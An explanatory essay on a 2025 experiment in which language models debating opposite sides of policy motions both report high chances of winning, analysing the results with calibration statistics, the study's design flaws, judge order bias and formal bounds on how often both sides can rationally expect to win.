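# Why language models assigned opposite sides of a debate both expect to win

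## What happens when two models are given opposite sides and asked who will win?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to instructions. Researchers can instruct one model to argue for a proposal and another to argue against it, and ask each after every speech how likely it is to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran such debates between February and May 2025 for *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, using models that newer ones have since surpassed.

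One of the motions Prasad and Nguyen used concerned recall elections for US governors, in which voters can remove a governor before the term ends. In a debate between two copies of one model, the experimenters assign one copy the Proposition, which argues for the motion, and the other the Opposition. They tell each copy that its opponent is a copy of itself. Each gives an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each of the three it states its chance of winning as a number from 0 to 100 and writes a private note. Prasad and Nguyen print one note that a Proposition debater wrote after its closing speech, evidently in a debate on this motion. They do not print the number that went with it, but the average in debates between copies was 64.1 after the opening speech, 69.1 after the rebuttal and 75.2 after the closing.

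Models on both sides usually put their own chance of winning well above 50 percent, even though only one can win. Their estimates rise as the debate goes on.

### Assigned sides and win reports

An *assigned side* is the position a debater has to defend, regardless of its own view. A language model is assigned a side through a few lines of instruction, so the same model can write a speech for recall elections in one conversation and a speech against them in the next. It can still favour one side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured several models' prior beliefs on questions of opinion, then compared debates in which a model argued for its own view with debates in which it argued against it. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. A debater assigned the side its model favours may therefore have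 a fair reason to report more than 50. But its opponent is a copy with the same leaning and has the harder side, so it should report less than 50 by about as much. A shared leaning can therefore explain a difference between the two reports, but not why both would be above 50.

The *win report* is a debater's numerical forecast of the verdict (Prasad and Nguyen collect it as a "bet"), not its opinion on the motion. A debater could, without contradicting itself, call recall elections a bad idea and give itself an 80 percent chance of winning when it argues for them.

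A debater's stated confidence is probably a rough number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live and to state their confidence in the guess. Ordinary chat models gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5 in 91.4 percent of replies, compared with 61.1 percent for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. If debaters round in the same way, a move from 70 to 75 may only be a step to the next round number, so the averages deserve more attention than any single report.

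### Calibration, and what a single winner adds

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Suppose a debater reports a 70 percent chance of winning in each of 100 debates. Its reports are calibrated if it wins 70 of them and 20 points too high if it wins 50. One debate can't show whether the debater is calibrated, because a debater whose true chance of winning is 70 percent still loses three times in ten.

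Michael and colleagues measure overconfidence as this gap, average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Across all their question sets, the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent correct, an excess of 9 points. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure. A debater that reported 90 percent confidence in half its debates and 50 percent in the other half, and won 70 percent of the debates in each half, would have a gap of zero even though every report was off by 20 points. Michael and colleagues therefore also calculate the expected calibration error. They group answers into bands by stated confidence, take the absolute gap within each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. The debater in this example would have an expected calibration error of 20 points.

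Both measures require an answer key. For the lifespan questions the experimenters had to work out the true probabilities from US Social Security life tables. A contest with one winner spares the observer that work. Exactly one of the two debaters wins, provided the rules allow no draw, so the pair's success rate is 50 percent whatever the motion and whatever the judge's taste. If the debaters report *a* and *b*, then

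average overconfidence of the pair = (*a* + *b*)/2 − 50.

Two debaters show *mutual overestimation* when their reported chances of winning add up to more than 100%. If both report 75%, the excess is 25 points per debater, which anyone can calculate before the judge gives a verdict. In the debates between copies of the same model, the excess per debater was 14.1 points after the opening speeches and 25.2 after the closing ones.

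If two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%, at least one estimate is too high, but the sum doesn't show which. For example, if one debater reports 90% and the other 60%, the 90% may be right. Estimates that add up to 100% can also be wrong. If two debaters always report 90% and 10% but win equally often, both are far off. It is harder to tell whether a sum above 100% means that either debater reasoned badly, because each might know something the other doesn't.

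The fixed total has another advantage, which Prasad and Nguyen give as a reason for using a contest. On factual questions, how overconfident a model looks depends partly on how hard the questions are. When Michael and colleagues asked for a lifespan to within one year, the models were 34.2 percent confident, but their true chance of being right was 9.6 percent. When the guess only had to land within 20 years, the same models were underconfident, at 80.5 percent against a true chance of 92.0 percent. An experimenter can therefore get either result by choosing the questions. Choosing a harder debate motion doesn't have this effect, because whatever makes it harder for one side to win makes it easier for the other.

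Assigning two models opposite sides also makes a rise in confidence easier to judge. Confidence that grows during an argument is often justified. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which studied debate judges rather than debaters, judges who heard a single adviser with no opponent went from 57 to 73 percent confident while their accuracy fell. In one of the debate conditions, the judges' confidence and accuracy both rose. Telling these two cases apart requires the answer key. A rise in the average of two debaters' reported chances of winning can be judged without one, because their joint success rate is 50 percent from the opening speeches to the close. This rise in the average report from first speech to last is called *confidence escalation*.

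### Which kind of overconfidence a win report measures

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists call "overconfidence". Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, as when a student expects 80 marks and gets 60. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly against others, as when a student expects to come top of the class and comes in the middle. Overprecision is being too sure of an answer, as when a student is 95 percent sure that her mark lies between 78 and 82 but has no grounds for such a narrow range. In Moore and Healy's experiments with people, the first two errors tended to run in opposite directions. People overestimated how well they had done on difficult tasks but believed they were worse than others, and the reverse happened on easy tasks. So a model's overconfidence about facts does not show that it will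 also overrate itself against a rival.

Winning depends on how a debater compares with its opponent, so a debater's estimate of its chance of winning mainly measures overplacement, the tendency to rate oneself too highly relative to others. A debater that overrated its own speeches and its opponent's by the same amount would still report a 50% chance of winning.

Overprecision comes in as well, and a little algebra shows how. Let *d* be the lead in quality with which a debater credits itself, and *s* its uncertainty about how the judge will see that lead. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the win report is

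100 × Φ(*d*/*s*),

where Φ gives the share of the curve that lies below a value. With a lead of half a unit and an uncertainty of one unit, the report is 69. Halve the uncertainty and it becomes 84, with no change in the lead. With no lead at all the report is 50, however small the uncertainty. On this picture both reports can exceed 50 only if each debater puts itself ahead, and excessive certainty then magnifies the claim.

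A single number cannot separate the margin a side expects from how sure it is of that margin. Michael and colleagues describe a similar problem with their question "How sure are you that this answer is correct?", which mixes overestimation with overprecision, because being too sure of an answer means overestimating one's chance of being right. They instead ask for an expected score on a whole test and then, separately, how sure the respondent is of that estimate. The equivalent in a debate would be to ask each side what margin it expects and, separately, how sure it is.

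### Where the experiment came from

Most research on models' stated confidence has used questions with known answers, and Prasad and Nguyen present their study as an extension of that work to a setting in which an opponent answers back. Earlier studies had already found models overconfident. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) describes a study in which people who had overrated themselves lowered their estimates after doing the task, though not quite far enough. The chatbots didn't lower theirs, and if anything they became more overconfident, even after doing poorly. The researchers collected the data over two years, and the pattern persisted across successive versions of the models. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was less sensitive than people to the difficulty of a question, and that its overconfidence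 shrank when the experimenters asked for a confidence figure separately from the answer.

The debate result is more puzzling because some models from about the same period could give numbers near 50 percent when the odds were near even, at least when they had no side to defend. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan test, the true chance of success was, on average, only a little above one half. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5 percent confidence and scored 54.2 percent, and their confidence closely followed the true probability from question to question. The chat models averaged 66.5 percent confidence but scored 52.8 percent.

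The debate format comes from AI safety research. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes the idea as two AI agents arguing for opposing positions while a human judge picks the winner, in the hope that competition will reward the truthful debater. Quanta Magazine recounts two caveats from the original proposal, that people tend to believe what they want to hear and that some are better than others at judging debates. Both concern the judge, whereas Prasad and Nguyen looked at the debaters' own estimates of who would win.

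### Debates in which a model may change its answer

Researchers also use the word "debate" for *multi-agent deliberation*, a different procedure in which several models, with no assigned sides, exchange answers and reasons to reach one joint answer. In an example from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two models consider a question about cause and effect. Qwen3 speaks first and persuades DeepSeek-R1 to revise its conclusion, and both settle on the correct answer, "no". The instructions in such experiments invite revision. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) shows each model the other's answer and reasoning, then asks for an "updated answer" and a confidence score out of 10. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tells each model to pay special attention to the other debaters' confidence scores and to look harder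 at answers with low scores.

Confidence also rises in deliberation. In *CRAwDAD*, a model that conceded to its opponent usually became considerably more confident, and a model that held its position did not become less confident. But in a deliberation, confidence refers to the chance that an answer is correct, not the chance of winning. Two models that agree on "no" at 90 percent each may both be right, so a total of 180 percent is not a sign of error. The total has to stay within 100 percent only while the models hold conflicting answers. Revision can also help. Vamosi and Forkert counted 577 cases in which the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90 percent confidence and the exchange then corrected it.

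A debater must defend its assigned side in every speech, so if the Opposition makes the better case on recall elections, the Proposition can concede the point only in its win report and private note. On average, the number in the win report rises, where one would expect it to fall. Could both debaters be reasonable, given what each has in front of it, or must at least one have made a mistake? Is the number an estimate or more advocacy? Would the same model answer 50 if it read the same speeches with no side to defend? Why does an opponent's rebuttal not lower the number, and do human debaters and lawyers show the same pattern? If a change of instructions does lower the reports, someone still has to check whether they then predict the winner any better. Anyone who wants to use debating models to supervise an AI system, or a group of deliberating models to reach an answer, will also want to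 know how much all this affects the verdict.

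## How was the main experiment run, and what did it find?

Prasad and Nguyen ran 240 debates among ten models from early 2025. Six were from American companies: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google. The other four were Chinese: DeepSeek's chat model, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger R1, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B. The models debated six policy motions, including the recall of governors, equal airtime for political parties on television news, and a common carbon market for the G20 countries. The experiment had four versions of 60 debates each. Each side gave three win reports per debate, so the results are based on 1,440 numbers.

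### What a debater has read when it gives its number

Both sides write their opening speeches at the same time, unlike in most debates, where one side speaks first and the other replies. Each debater knows only the motion and its assigned side at that point, so it gives its first win report before seeing any of its opponent's case. The two sides also write their rebuttals and closing speeches at the same time. Each debater sees both openings when it writes its rebuttal, but doesn't see its opponent's rebuttal until it writes its closing speech.

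| Win report given after | Own speeches so far | Opponent's speeches read so far |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 0 |
| Rebuttal | 2 | 1 |
| Closing | 3 | 2 |

A debater has therefore always seen one more speech from its own side than from the other, and it gives its last confidence rating without having read its opponent's closing speech. This is only a weak reason for optimism, because the opponent is writing a speech too, and a debater that takes this into account has no reason to treat its own latest speech as an advantage.

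The step from opening to rebuttal is probably the most informative part of the design, because that is when debaters first read their opponent's case. Some should raise their confidence of winning and others should lower it, depending on whether that case is weaker or stronger than they had assumed. Average confidence rose at this step in all four versions, by between 4.8 and 5.9 points.

### The four versions of the experiment

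In one version, different models debated each other, and each model took part in 11 to 13 debates. The average reported confidence in winning, across all models, is too high if it exceeds 50%. A single model's average could reasonably be higher, even 70%, because a strong model may win most of its debates.

The other three versions are self-debates, which remove that excuse. Each model debated a copy of itself six times, so it gave twelve reports after each round, and over both sides of those debates its success rate is 50 percent by construction. The three versions differ in what the experimenters told the copies:

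- In the plain self-debates, they told each copy that its opponent was the same model and equally able. A copy could work out from this that its chance was about even, but nobody stated the figure.
- In the "exactly 50 percent" self-debates, they stated the figure.
- In the public-bet self-debates, they let each copy see the other's bets. In the other versions the bets were private.

| Version | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Rise | Debates ending with both sides above 75 |
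|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 10.3 | 61.7% |
| Self-debate, plain | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 | 35.0% |
| Self-debate, "exactly 50 percent" | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 | 0% |
| Self-debate, public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 10.7 | 33.3% |

When different models debated each other, their reported confidence started 22.9 points too high per debater and finished 33.3 points too high. In the plain self-debates, where the opponents were equal, confidence started about 9 points lower but rose slightly more. The rise during a debate therefore does not seem to depend on believing that the opponent is weaker.

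Making the bets public changed almost nothing. The averages stayed within about a point of those in the plain self-debates in all three rounds, and the share of debates in which both sides ended above 75 was nearly the same. One might have expected a larger effect, because a debater that claims a 70 percent chance of winning has good reason to doubt that estimate when it sees a copy of itself claim the same.

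The last column is useful because a few extremely confident debaters could raise the average even if most were sensible. Both sides finished above 75 in 37 of the 60 debates between different models, 21 of the plain self-debates and 20 of the self-debates with public bets. The two reports in each of these debates therefore add up to more than 150. The threshold of 75 is arbitrary, and because models often give round numbers, it may matter a lot whether a report of exactly 75 counts. The zero for the "exactly 50 percent" debates means that no pair was wildly overconfident, but many could still have been mildly so.

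### How much the models differ

The averages pool ten rather different models.

| Model | Different models: opening | Different models: closing | Plain self-debate: opening | "Exactly 50 percent": opening | Public bets: opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7 | 83.3 | 71.3 | 54.6 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 82.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek chat | 74.6 | 80.0 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
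| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 79.1 | 86.4 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 | 64.0 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.5 | 88.3 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 82.1 | 67.1 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 | 84.5 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 73.3 | 88.8 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 64.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 92.8 | 70.8 | 50.4 | 71.7 |

Against other models, all ten models opened with average confidence well above 50, and nine became more confident as the debate went on. Gemma 3 27B rose the most, by about 21 points. It had one of the lowest opening averages and one of the highest closing ones, so a model's opening confidence did not reliably predict its closing confidence. QwQ-32B finished at 92.8, which would be accurate only if it won about eleven of its twelve debates.

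Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception. Its average slipped from 65.4 to 64.0 against other models, and its average opening report was below 50 in all three kinds of self-debate. Two copies' opening reports therefore added up to less than 100 on average, so the finding that both sides expect to win holds for most of these models but not all. Gemini's answers also varied too widely to show consistent modesty. In the plain self-debates, the standard deviation of its opening reports was 27 points, compared with about 5 for DeepSeek's chat model, so it must have given some very low numbers and some high ones. Perhaps it sometimes read the "bet" as a stake rather than a probability.

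The three models that write out long reasoning before they answer (o3-mini, QwQ-32B and the distilled DeepSeek-R1) had the three highest opening averages against other models. Better debating skill might explain that, but it can't explain their average of 72.5 in the plain self-debates, where the other seven averaged 60.5. This gap is surprising because reasoning models did so much better in the lifespan test of Michael and colleagues. Three small models are too few for a general rule, but long reasoning evidently did not stop these three from expecting to beat themselves.

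### The debates in which both copies knew the odds

In the debates where models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, their stated confidence began at 50.0 and rose to 57.1 two speeches later. This rise is the study's most striking result at first sight, but the results for individual models complicate it.

The opening average of 50.0 is partly luck. o3-mini did answer 50 in all twelve of its opening reports, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ-32B came very close. But Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36.3 and Qwen-Max 43.3, both with widely scattered answers, which pulled the overall average down from the other eight models' 52.6.

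The same two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, account for about half of the total rise. An average rise of 7.1 points across ten models is 71 points in total, so these two must have risen by roughly 18 points each. They started at an average of about 40, so more than half of their rise was a correction toward the right answer, 50.

The remaining eight models rose from 52.6 to about 57, an increase of between 4 and 5 points. That is a better estimate of how far a typical model drifted after hearing the exact odds, and it is less than half the rise in the plain self-debates. Excluding the two erratic models barely changes the closing average of 57.1, because they ended at about the same level as the other eight. The evidence that debaters end up too confident even when they know the odds is therefore stronger than the evidence that their confidence rises by 7 points.

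In the "exactly 50 percent" debates, 5.8 of the 7.1 points came between the opening and the rebuttal, and only 1.3 between the rebuttal and the closing. In the plain self-debates, the second step was larger than the first. The "exactly 50 percent" debates therefore show no sign of a steady climb that would continue in a longer debate, though three measurements are not many to judge by.

### Why the jury's verdicts play no part

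A panel of AI judges decided who won the debates between different models. If the verdicts were reliable, comparing each model's reported confidence with its win record would show which models were overconfident and by how much. Prasad and Nguyen did not use the verdicts and relied instead on the fact that only one side can win.

The judges were unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates (38.3 percent), and they gave the win to the Opposition in 43 (71.7 percent). Flipping a fair coin 60 times would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand tries.

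There are two obvious explanations, and the data can't distinguish between them. The Opposition may have had the easier job, since motions that propose a detailed new scheme give the other side plenty to attack, and with only six motions, a few uneven ones would be enough to skew the total. Or the judges may have favoured whichever speech they read last, since their prompt put the Opposition's speech second in every round.

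Later research makes an order effect quite plausible. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studied AI judges of legal disputes between AI advocates. The researchers reran some trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order and found that eight of the judge models had a significant preference for one position in the order. Some verdicts were also unstable, changing in ways that no fixed preference would explain.

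Such effects can be large. In one test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges running on a Gemma model were right 77.0 percent of the time before the debate. Afterwards, they were right 94.8 percent of the time if the correct argument came first and 29.3 percent if it came second. These judges favoured the first argument, however, whereas Prasad and Nguyen's jury would have had to favour the second for order to explain the Opposition's wins. The paper concludes that the direction of the bias depends on the format and the judge, and it recommends presenting every debate in both orders. Prasad and Nguyen's jury saw each debate in only one order, so without a rerun in the other order, nobody can tell how many of its 43 verdicts for the Opposition were due to the arguments rather than their order.

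The study's averages don't depend on any of this, since the pair's success rate is 50 percent whichever side wins. But if the Opposition has a real advantage, the statement in the "exactly 50 percent" debates that a copy's chance is exactly 50 percent would be true on average over the two sides and false for each of them. A copy arguing for the Opposition that raised its estimate from 50 to 65 percent would then be getting closer to the truth, provided that its twin on the other side lowered its estimate by as much, which the twins on average did not do.

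### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The 9 June 2025 version of the paper, which Prasad and Nguyen posted about two weeks after the first, contains several inconsistencies. Most are slips that don't change the main results, but two affect what certain numbers mean.

The more serious slip concerns the self-debates with public bets. Prasad and Nguyen's tables label this version as one in which the copies were not told that their chance was exactly 50 percent, but the prompt in the appendix includes that statement. If the prompt is right, the comparison changes, because making bets public would have undone the effect of stating the odds and pushed the opening average from 50.0 back up to 63.5.

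The results for individual models suggest that the tables are right and the printed prompt is wrong. When o3-mini was given the exact odds, it answered 50 every time. It opened at 70.0 in the plain self-debates and at 72.1 in those with public bets. QwQ-32B shows the same pattern, with 50.4, 70.8 and 71.7. If the prompt for public bets had also stated the odds, both models would probably have opened near 50 there too. Most likely, someone copied the wrong prompt into the appendix, though only the records of the run could prove it.

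The other important error is in a supplementary run, in which five of the ten models debated over four rounds instead of three. The average opening report was 49.7, far below the 72.9 of the main debates between different models. Prasad and Nguyen attribute this to the choice of models, but that can't be the reason, since the same five opened at about 73 against other models in the main experiment, almost exactly the average for all ten. In the "exactly 50 percent" debates, they opened at about 47. The four-round run looks much like one in which the models were told the odds, and the prompt with the 50 percent sentence may have been used by mistake. Until someone clears this up, the run is poor evidence about longer debates, and it doesn't show that some models start out calibrated without being told the odds.

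The paper also contains two clerical errors. Prasad and Nguyen give the "grand overall" average for the opening reports in all four versions as 62.6 in the appendix, but give a different figure elsewhere. The four opening averages in the table above average 62.6, so the appendix is right. They also write that both sides finished above 50 in 61.7 percent of debates, but their own count of closing pairs gives 87.5 percent for all 240 debates. The 61.7 percent figure is the share of debates between different models in which both sides finished above 75. They seem to have put it in the wrong sentence, which makes the result look weaker than it is.

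The larger figure, 87.5 percent of 240 debates, would mean that both sides finished above 50 in 210 debates. In one of the four versions, the experimenters told both copies that their chance was exactly 50 percent. The other three versions account for at most 180 of the 210, so both sides would have ended up expecting to win in at least 30 of the 60 debates in the 50 percent version.

### How far 120 reports are 120 pieces of evidence

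Each version of the experiment produces 120 reports per round, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will make the results look more certain than they are. The two reports in a debate share a motion and, after the opening, a transcript. In a self-debate, they also come from the same model. Each model supplies about a tenth of the reports, so a model's tendency to answer 75, for example, would affect many of them.

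A cautious way to handle this is to count each model as a single observation, which leaves ten. The opening average in the plain self-debates is still 64.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 57 to 71, which is wide but entirely above 50. For the rise in the debates between different models, the same method gives an average of about 10 points and an interval from roughly 6 to 15. Both main findings therefore hold with a sample of ten, but the exact figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

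This calculation treats the ten models as a sample of models in general, but they are only loosely one, because several come from the same companies and all date from about the same time. The calculation also doesn't account for the choice of motions. There were only six, all on public policy, so the study doesn't show whether models would be as confident in a debate about a scientific question or a point of law.

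### Has anyone repeated it on newer models?

No one appears to have published a rerun of the experiment on models from late 2025 or 2026. The direct evidence therefore comes from ten models that their makers have since replaced with far more capable ones. Two related studies only partly substitute for a rerun.

The study closest in date, *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), tracked the stated confidence of three newer models over five turns of conversation, with each model building on its own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, by about 3 points on average, and neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a significant rise, although the researchers had predicted that confidence would increase. On open-ended questions, the type most like a debate motion, Claude's confidence fell from about 87 percent to about 78 percent.

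The test was too different from the debates to show that newer models no longer grow more confident as they argue. The models had no opponent and no side to defend. On factual and technical questions, their confidence started at 98 to 100 percent, which left little or no room for a rise. With 15 observations per model, the study could also easily have missed a small rise. It does suggest that a model's confidence doesn't go up just because the model keeps talking. If that also held for the models of early 2025, the rise in the debates would have to come from something about the contest, such as the opponent or the assigned side.

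The two models in *CRAwDAD* each had an opponent, and neither ever stated a confidence below 60 percent, which resembles the behaviour of Prasad and Nguyen's debaters. But they had no assigned side and were instructed to be confident, so the high numbers may come as much from the prompt as from the models.

A proper rerun would take few resources, because the experiment consists of 240 short debates and needs no judge or answer key. It could also correct the weak points by using more motions and checking that each version sends the intended prompt.

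## When is it a mistake for both sides to expect to win?

Two debaters can both have good reason to expect to win, even though they can't both win. Two card players who each hold an excellent hand may both be right to bet on themselves, because neither can see the other's cards. So it is not "a logical impossibility," as Prasad and Nguyen call it, for both debaters to put their chance of winning above 75 percent.

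In Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, each debater reports its expectation of winning after writing its latest speech and before reading its opponent's, so the two always know slightly different things. It would be fair to call their combined expectations impossible if both had read the same speeches, as the two models in Prasad and Nguyen's hypothesis have.

### How both debaters can rightly say 75 percent

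Suppose each side gives one speech, which is equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the other side's. The stronger speech wins, and a coin toss decides ties. Each debater knows how strong its own speech is but hasn't read the other one.

Half the time, a debater with a strong speech faces a weak one and is certain to win. The other half, it faces another strong speech, and a coin toss decides the winner. Its chance of winning is therefore 50 + 25 = 75 percent. By the same reasoning, a debater with a weak speech has a 25 percent chance.

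| Proposition's speech | Opposition's speech | Share of debates | Proposition reports | Opposition reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 25% | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Strong | Weak | 25% | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Weak | Strong | 25% | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Weak | Weak | 25% | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In a quarter of the debates, both sides estimate a 75% chance of winning. Neither is making a mistake, because debaters win three in four of the debates in which they give that estimate, so both are perfectly calibrated. Two estimates that add up to 150% in one debate therefore don't prove bad reasoning.

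This example is as extreme as such cases get. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, worked out which combinations of beliefs two rational agents can hold when they start from the same view and then learn different things. If both agents start at 50 percent and each is equally likely to end up at 75 or 25, their beliefs about an event can conflict in at most half of all cases. Two debaters who only ever say 75 or 25 can therefore both rightly say 75 in at most a quarter of debates.

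In a longer debate, the two sides have read more of the same speeches, so their private knowledge can less often justify both expecting to win. Suppose each side gives three speeches and the side with more strong ones wins, again with a coin toss for ties. By the time of the closing reports, both debaters have read the first two speeches from each side. If one side is ahead, both know it, and the side behind can't rightly claim more than a 25 percent chance of winning. Both can rightly claim 75 percent only if they are level, which happens in three eighths of debates, and both have just written a strong closing speech. That happens in 3/8 × 1/4 of all debates, or about 9 percent. In the experiment, however, the average report went up as the shared transcript grew.

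Two copies of one model probably have even less justification for both expecting to win. They follow the same template for every part of the speech, so one copy's closing speech will rarely be enough better than the other's to decide the debate.

### Why the reports must average 50

Private information can explain high reports from both sides in some debates, but it can't raise the average over all debates. Half of all debaters win, so calibrated reports must average 50. In the table above, the two low reports in the bottom row offset the two high ones in the top row.

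Differences in skill don't change this, because low reports from a strong model's opponents should offset its high ones. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, likewise start from the condition that when any two experts forecast an event from different information, each expert's forecasts must average out to the rate at which the event happens.

Chance can't explain the closing average of 83 in the debates between different models. Calibrated debaters might happen to write more strong speeches than weak ones, but in the one-speech example the average of 120 reports would fall within 5 points of 50 about 19 times in 20.

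The low reports that should balance the high ones are missing. In the one-speech example, both sides doubt their chances in a quarter of debates. But in the 60 debates between different models, all 120 closing reports were above 50. In the plain self-debates, at least one side always finished above 50.

### How often both sides can report a high number

Calibration also limits how often both debaters can report a high number in the same debate. Take a threshold *t*, such as 75 percent. Let *p* be the share of debates in which both sides report at least *t*, and *s* the share in which exactly one does. The average number of high reports per debate is then 2*p* + *s*.

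If both sides give a high report, exactly one of them wins. If only one side does, that side may win or lose. So the number of high reports that win is at most *p* + *s* per debate. Calibration requires at least a share *t* of the high reports to win:

*p* + *s* ≥ *t*(2*p* + *s*).

Moving the terms around gives (1 − *t*)*s* ≥ (2*t* − 1)*p*. Since *p* and *s* can't add up to more than 1, *s* is at most 1 − *p*, and substituting this gives

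*p* ≤ (1 − *t*)/*t*.

Burdzy and Pitman prove an equivalent inequality for two experts. The limit is one third of debates for a threshold of 75 percent, one quarter for 80 percent, and one ninth for 90 percent.

Debaters can reach this limit. Suppose the Proposition makes a blunder that loses the debate in one third of debates, the Opposition does in another third, and a coin toss decides the rest. A debater notices its own blunder at once but hasn't yet seen its opponent's. If it has blundered, it rightly reports 0. If it hasn't, there is an even chance that its opponent has blundered or that a coin toss will decide, so it rightly reports 75. Both sides therefore report 75 only in the third of debates without a blunder. This is more often than in the one-speech example because the losing side sometimes knows for certain that it has lost.

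For a threshold of 51 percent, the limit is 96 percent of debates, so both sides may rightly expect to win nearly every time if each puts its chances only slightly above 50 percent. The finding that both sides usually end above 50 percent therefore does not by itself show that they are irrational. However, the debates between different models exceed even this limit, since both sides finished above 50 percent in all 60.

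In the debates between different models, both sides finished above 75 in 61.7 percent of cases, far above the limit of one third. If the true share were one third, 60 debates would usually produce between 13 and 27 such cases, but there were 37. The plain self-debates (35.0 percent) exceeded the limit by one debate, and those with public bets (33.3 percent) matched it exactly, so these figures alone do not prove that the models were mistaken in the self-debates.

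A stricter test is possible, because the limit of one third assumes that at least one side gives a high report in every debate. Prasad and Nguyen's counts show how often that really happened. Even if every debater that was alone in reporting more than 75 went on to win, the success rate of the high reports would be too low:

| Version | Both above 75 | One above 75 | Reports above 75 | Most that could have won | Highest possible success rate |
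|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 37 | 19 | 93 | 56 | 60% |
| Self-debate, plain | 21 | 20 | 62 | 41 | 66% |
| Self-debate, public bets | 20 | 21 | 61 | 41 | 67% |

All three versions fail, since debaters who report more than 75 should win more than 75 percent of the time. The failure is large in the debates between different models, but in the self-debates it depends on a few cases. The plain version would have passed if one debater had reported 75 or less in eight of the 21 debates where both reported more than 75. With samples this small, the average of all reports is much better evidence against the self-debaters than the number of debates where both sides reported more than 75.

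### When a rise in confidence is rational

The *martingale property* is the rule that a rational agent's probability must not be expected to move up or down on average as evidence arrives. *Martingale Score* (2025) states it for language models as

E[Δ*b* | *b* = *p*] = 0 for every *p*,

where *b* is the present belief and Δ*b* the next change in it. If a debater at 60 percent already expected to be at 70 after the next speech, it would have no reason to wait and should say 70 now.

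The one-speech example shows how this works in two steps. Before writing anything, a debater's chance of winning is 50 percent. After writing its speech, it is at 75 or 25, with equal chance, so the average is still 50. Then it reads the opponent's speech:

- From 75, it goes up to 100 if the opponent's speech is weak and down to 50 if it is strong, which averages 75.
- From 25, it goes up to 50 if the opponent's speech is weak and down to 0 if it is strong, which averages 25.

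A debater that goes from 75 to 100 because it read an opposing argument is right to become more confident. Prasad and Nguyen write that encountering opposing views should moderate extreme confidence, and they call the rise in the reports "anti-Bayesian". The average rise is irrational, as they say, but opposing arguments don't have to lower confidence. Every debater knows from the start that its opponent will argue against it, and a sensible first report already allows for that. Its confidence should change only if the opponent's speech is better or worse than it expected. The same goes for a debater's own speeches. It knew it would write a rebuttal, so having written one is no reason for more confidence unless the rebuttal is better than it expected.

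An individual rise of ten points, or even fifty, can therefore be rational, but an average rise of ten points over 120 reports can't be. An average fall would be irrational too. If the debaters had started at 73 and fallen to 50, their final reports would have been more accurate, but the predictable fall would have shown that their first reports were too high.

One possible defence of the debaters' rising confidence requires them to begin too pessimistic, but they began at 73. The defence is that the martingale property concerns an agent's own expectations, which may be wrong. A debater that always expected a brilliant opponent would find most opponents weaker than expected, and because it keeps no memory from one debate to the next, it would never correct that expectation. It could respond correctly to each speech and still become more confident on average.

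Researchers have turned the property into statistical tests, but not every test would catch the rise in the debates. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) fits a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, in which high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. But if every debater's reported belief rose by ten points, the slope would be zero, and the rise would show up only in the line's constant term. A test of the debates therefore has to check both the slope and the constant term.

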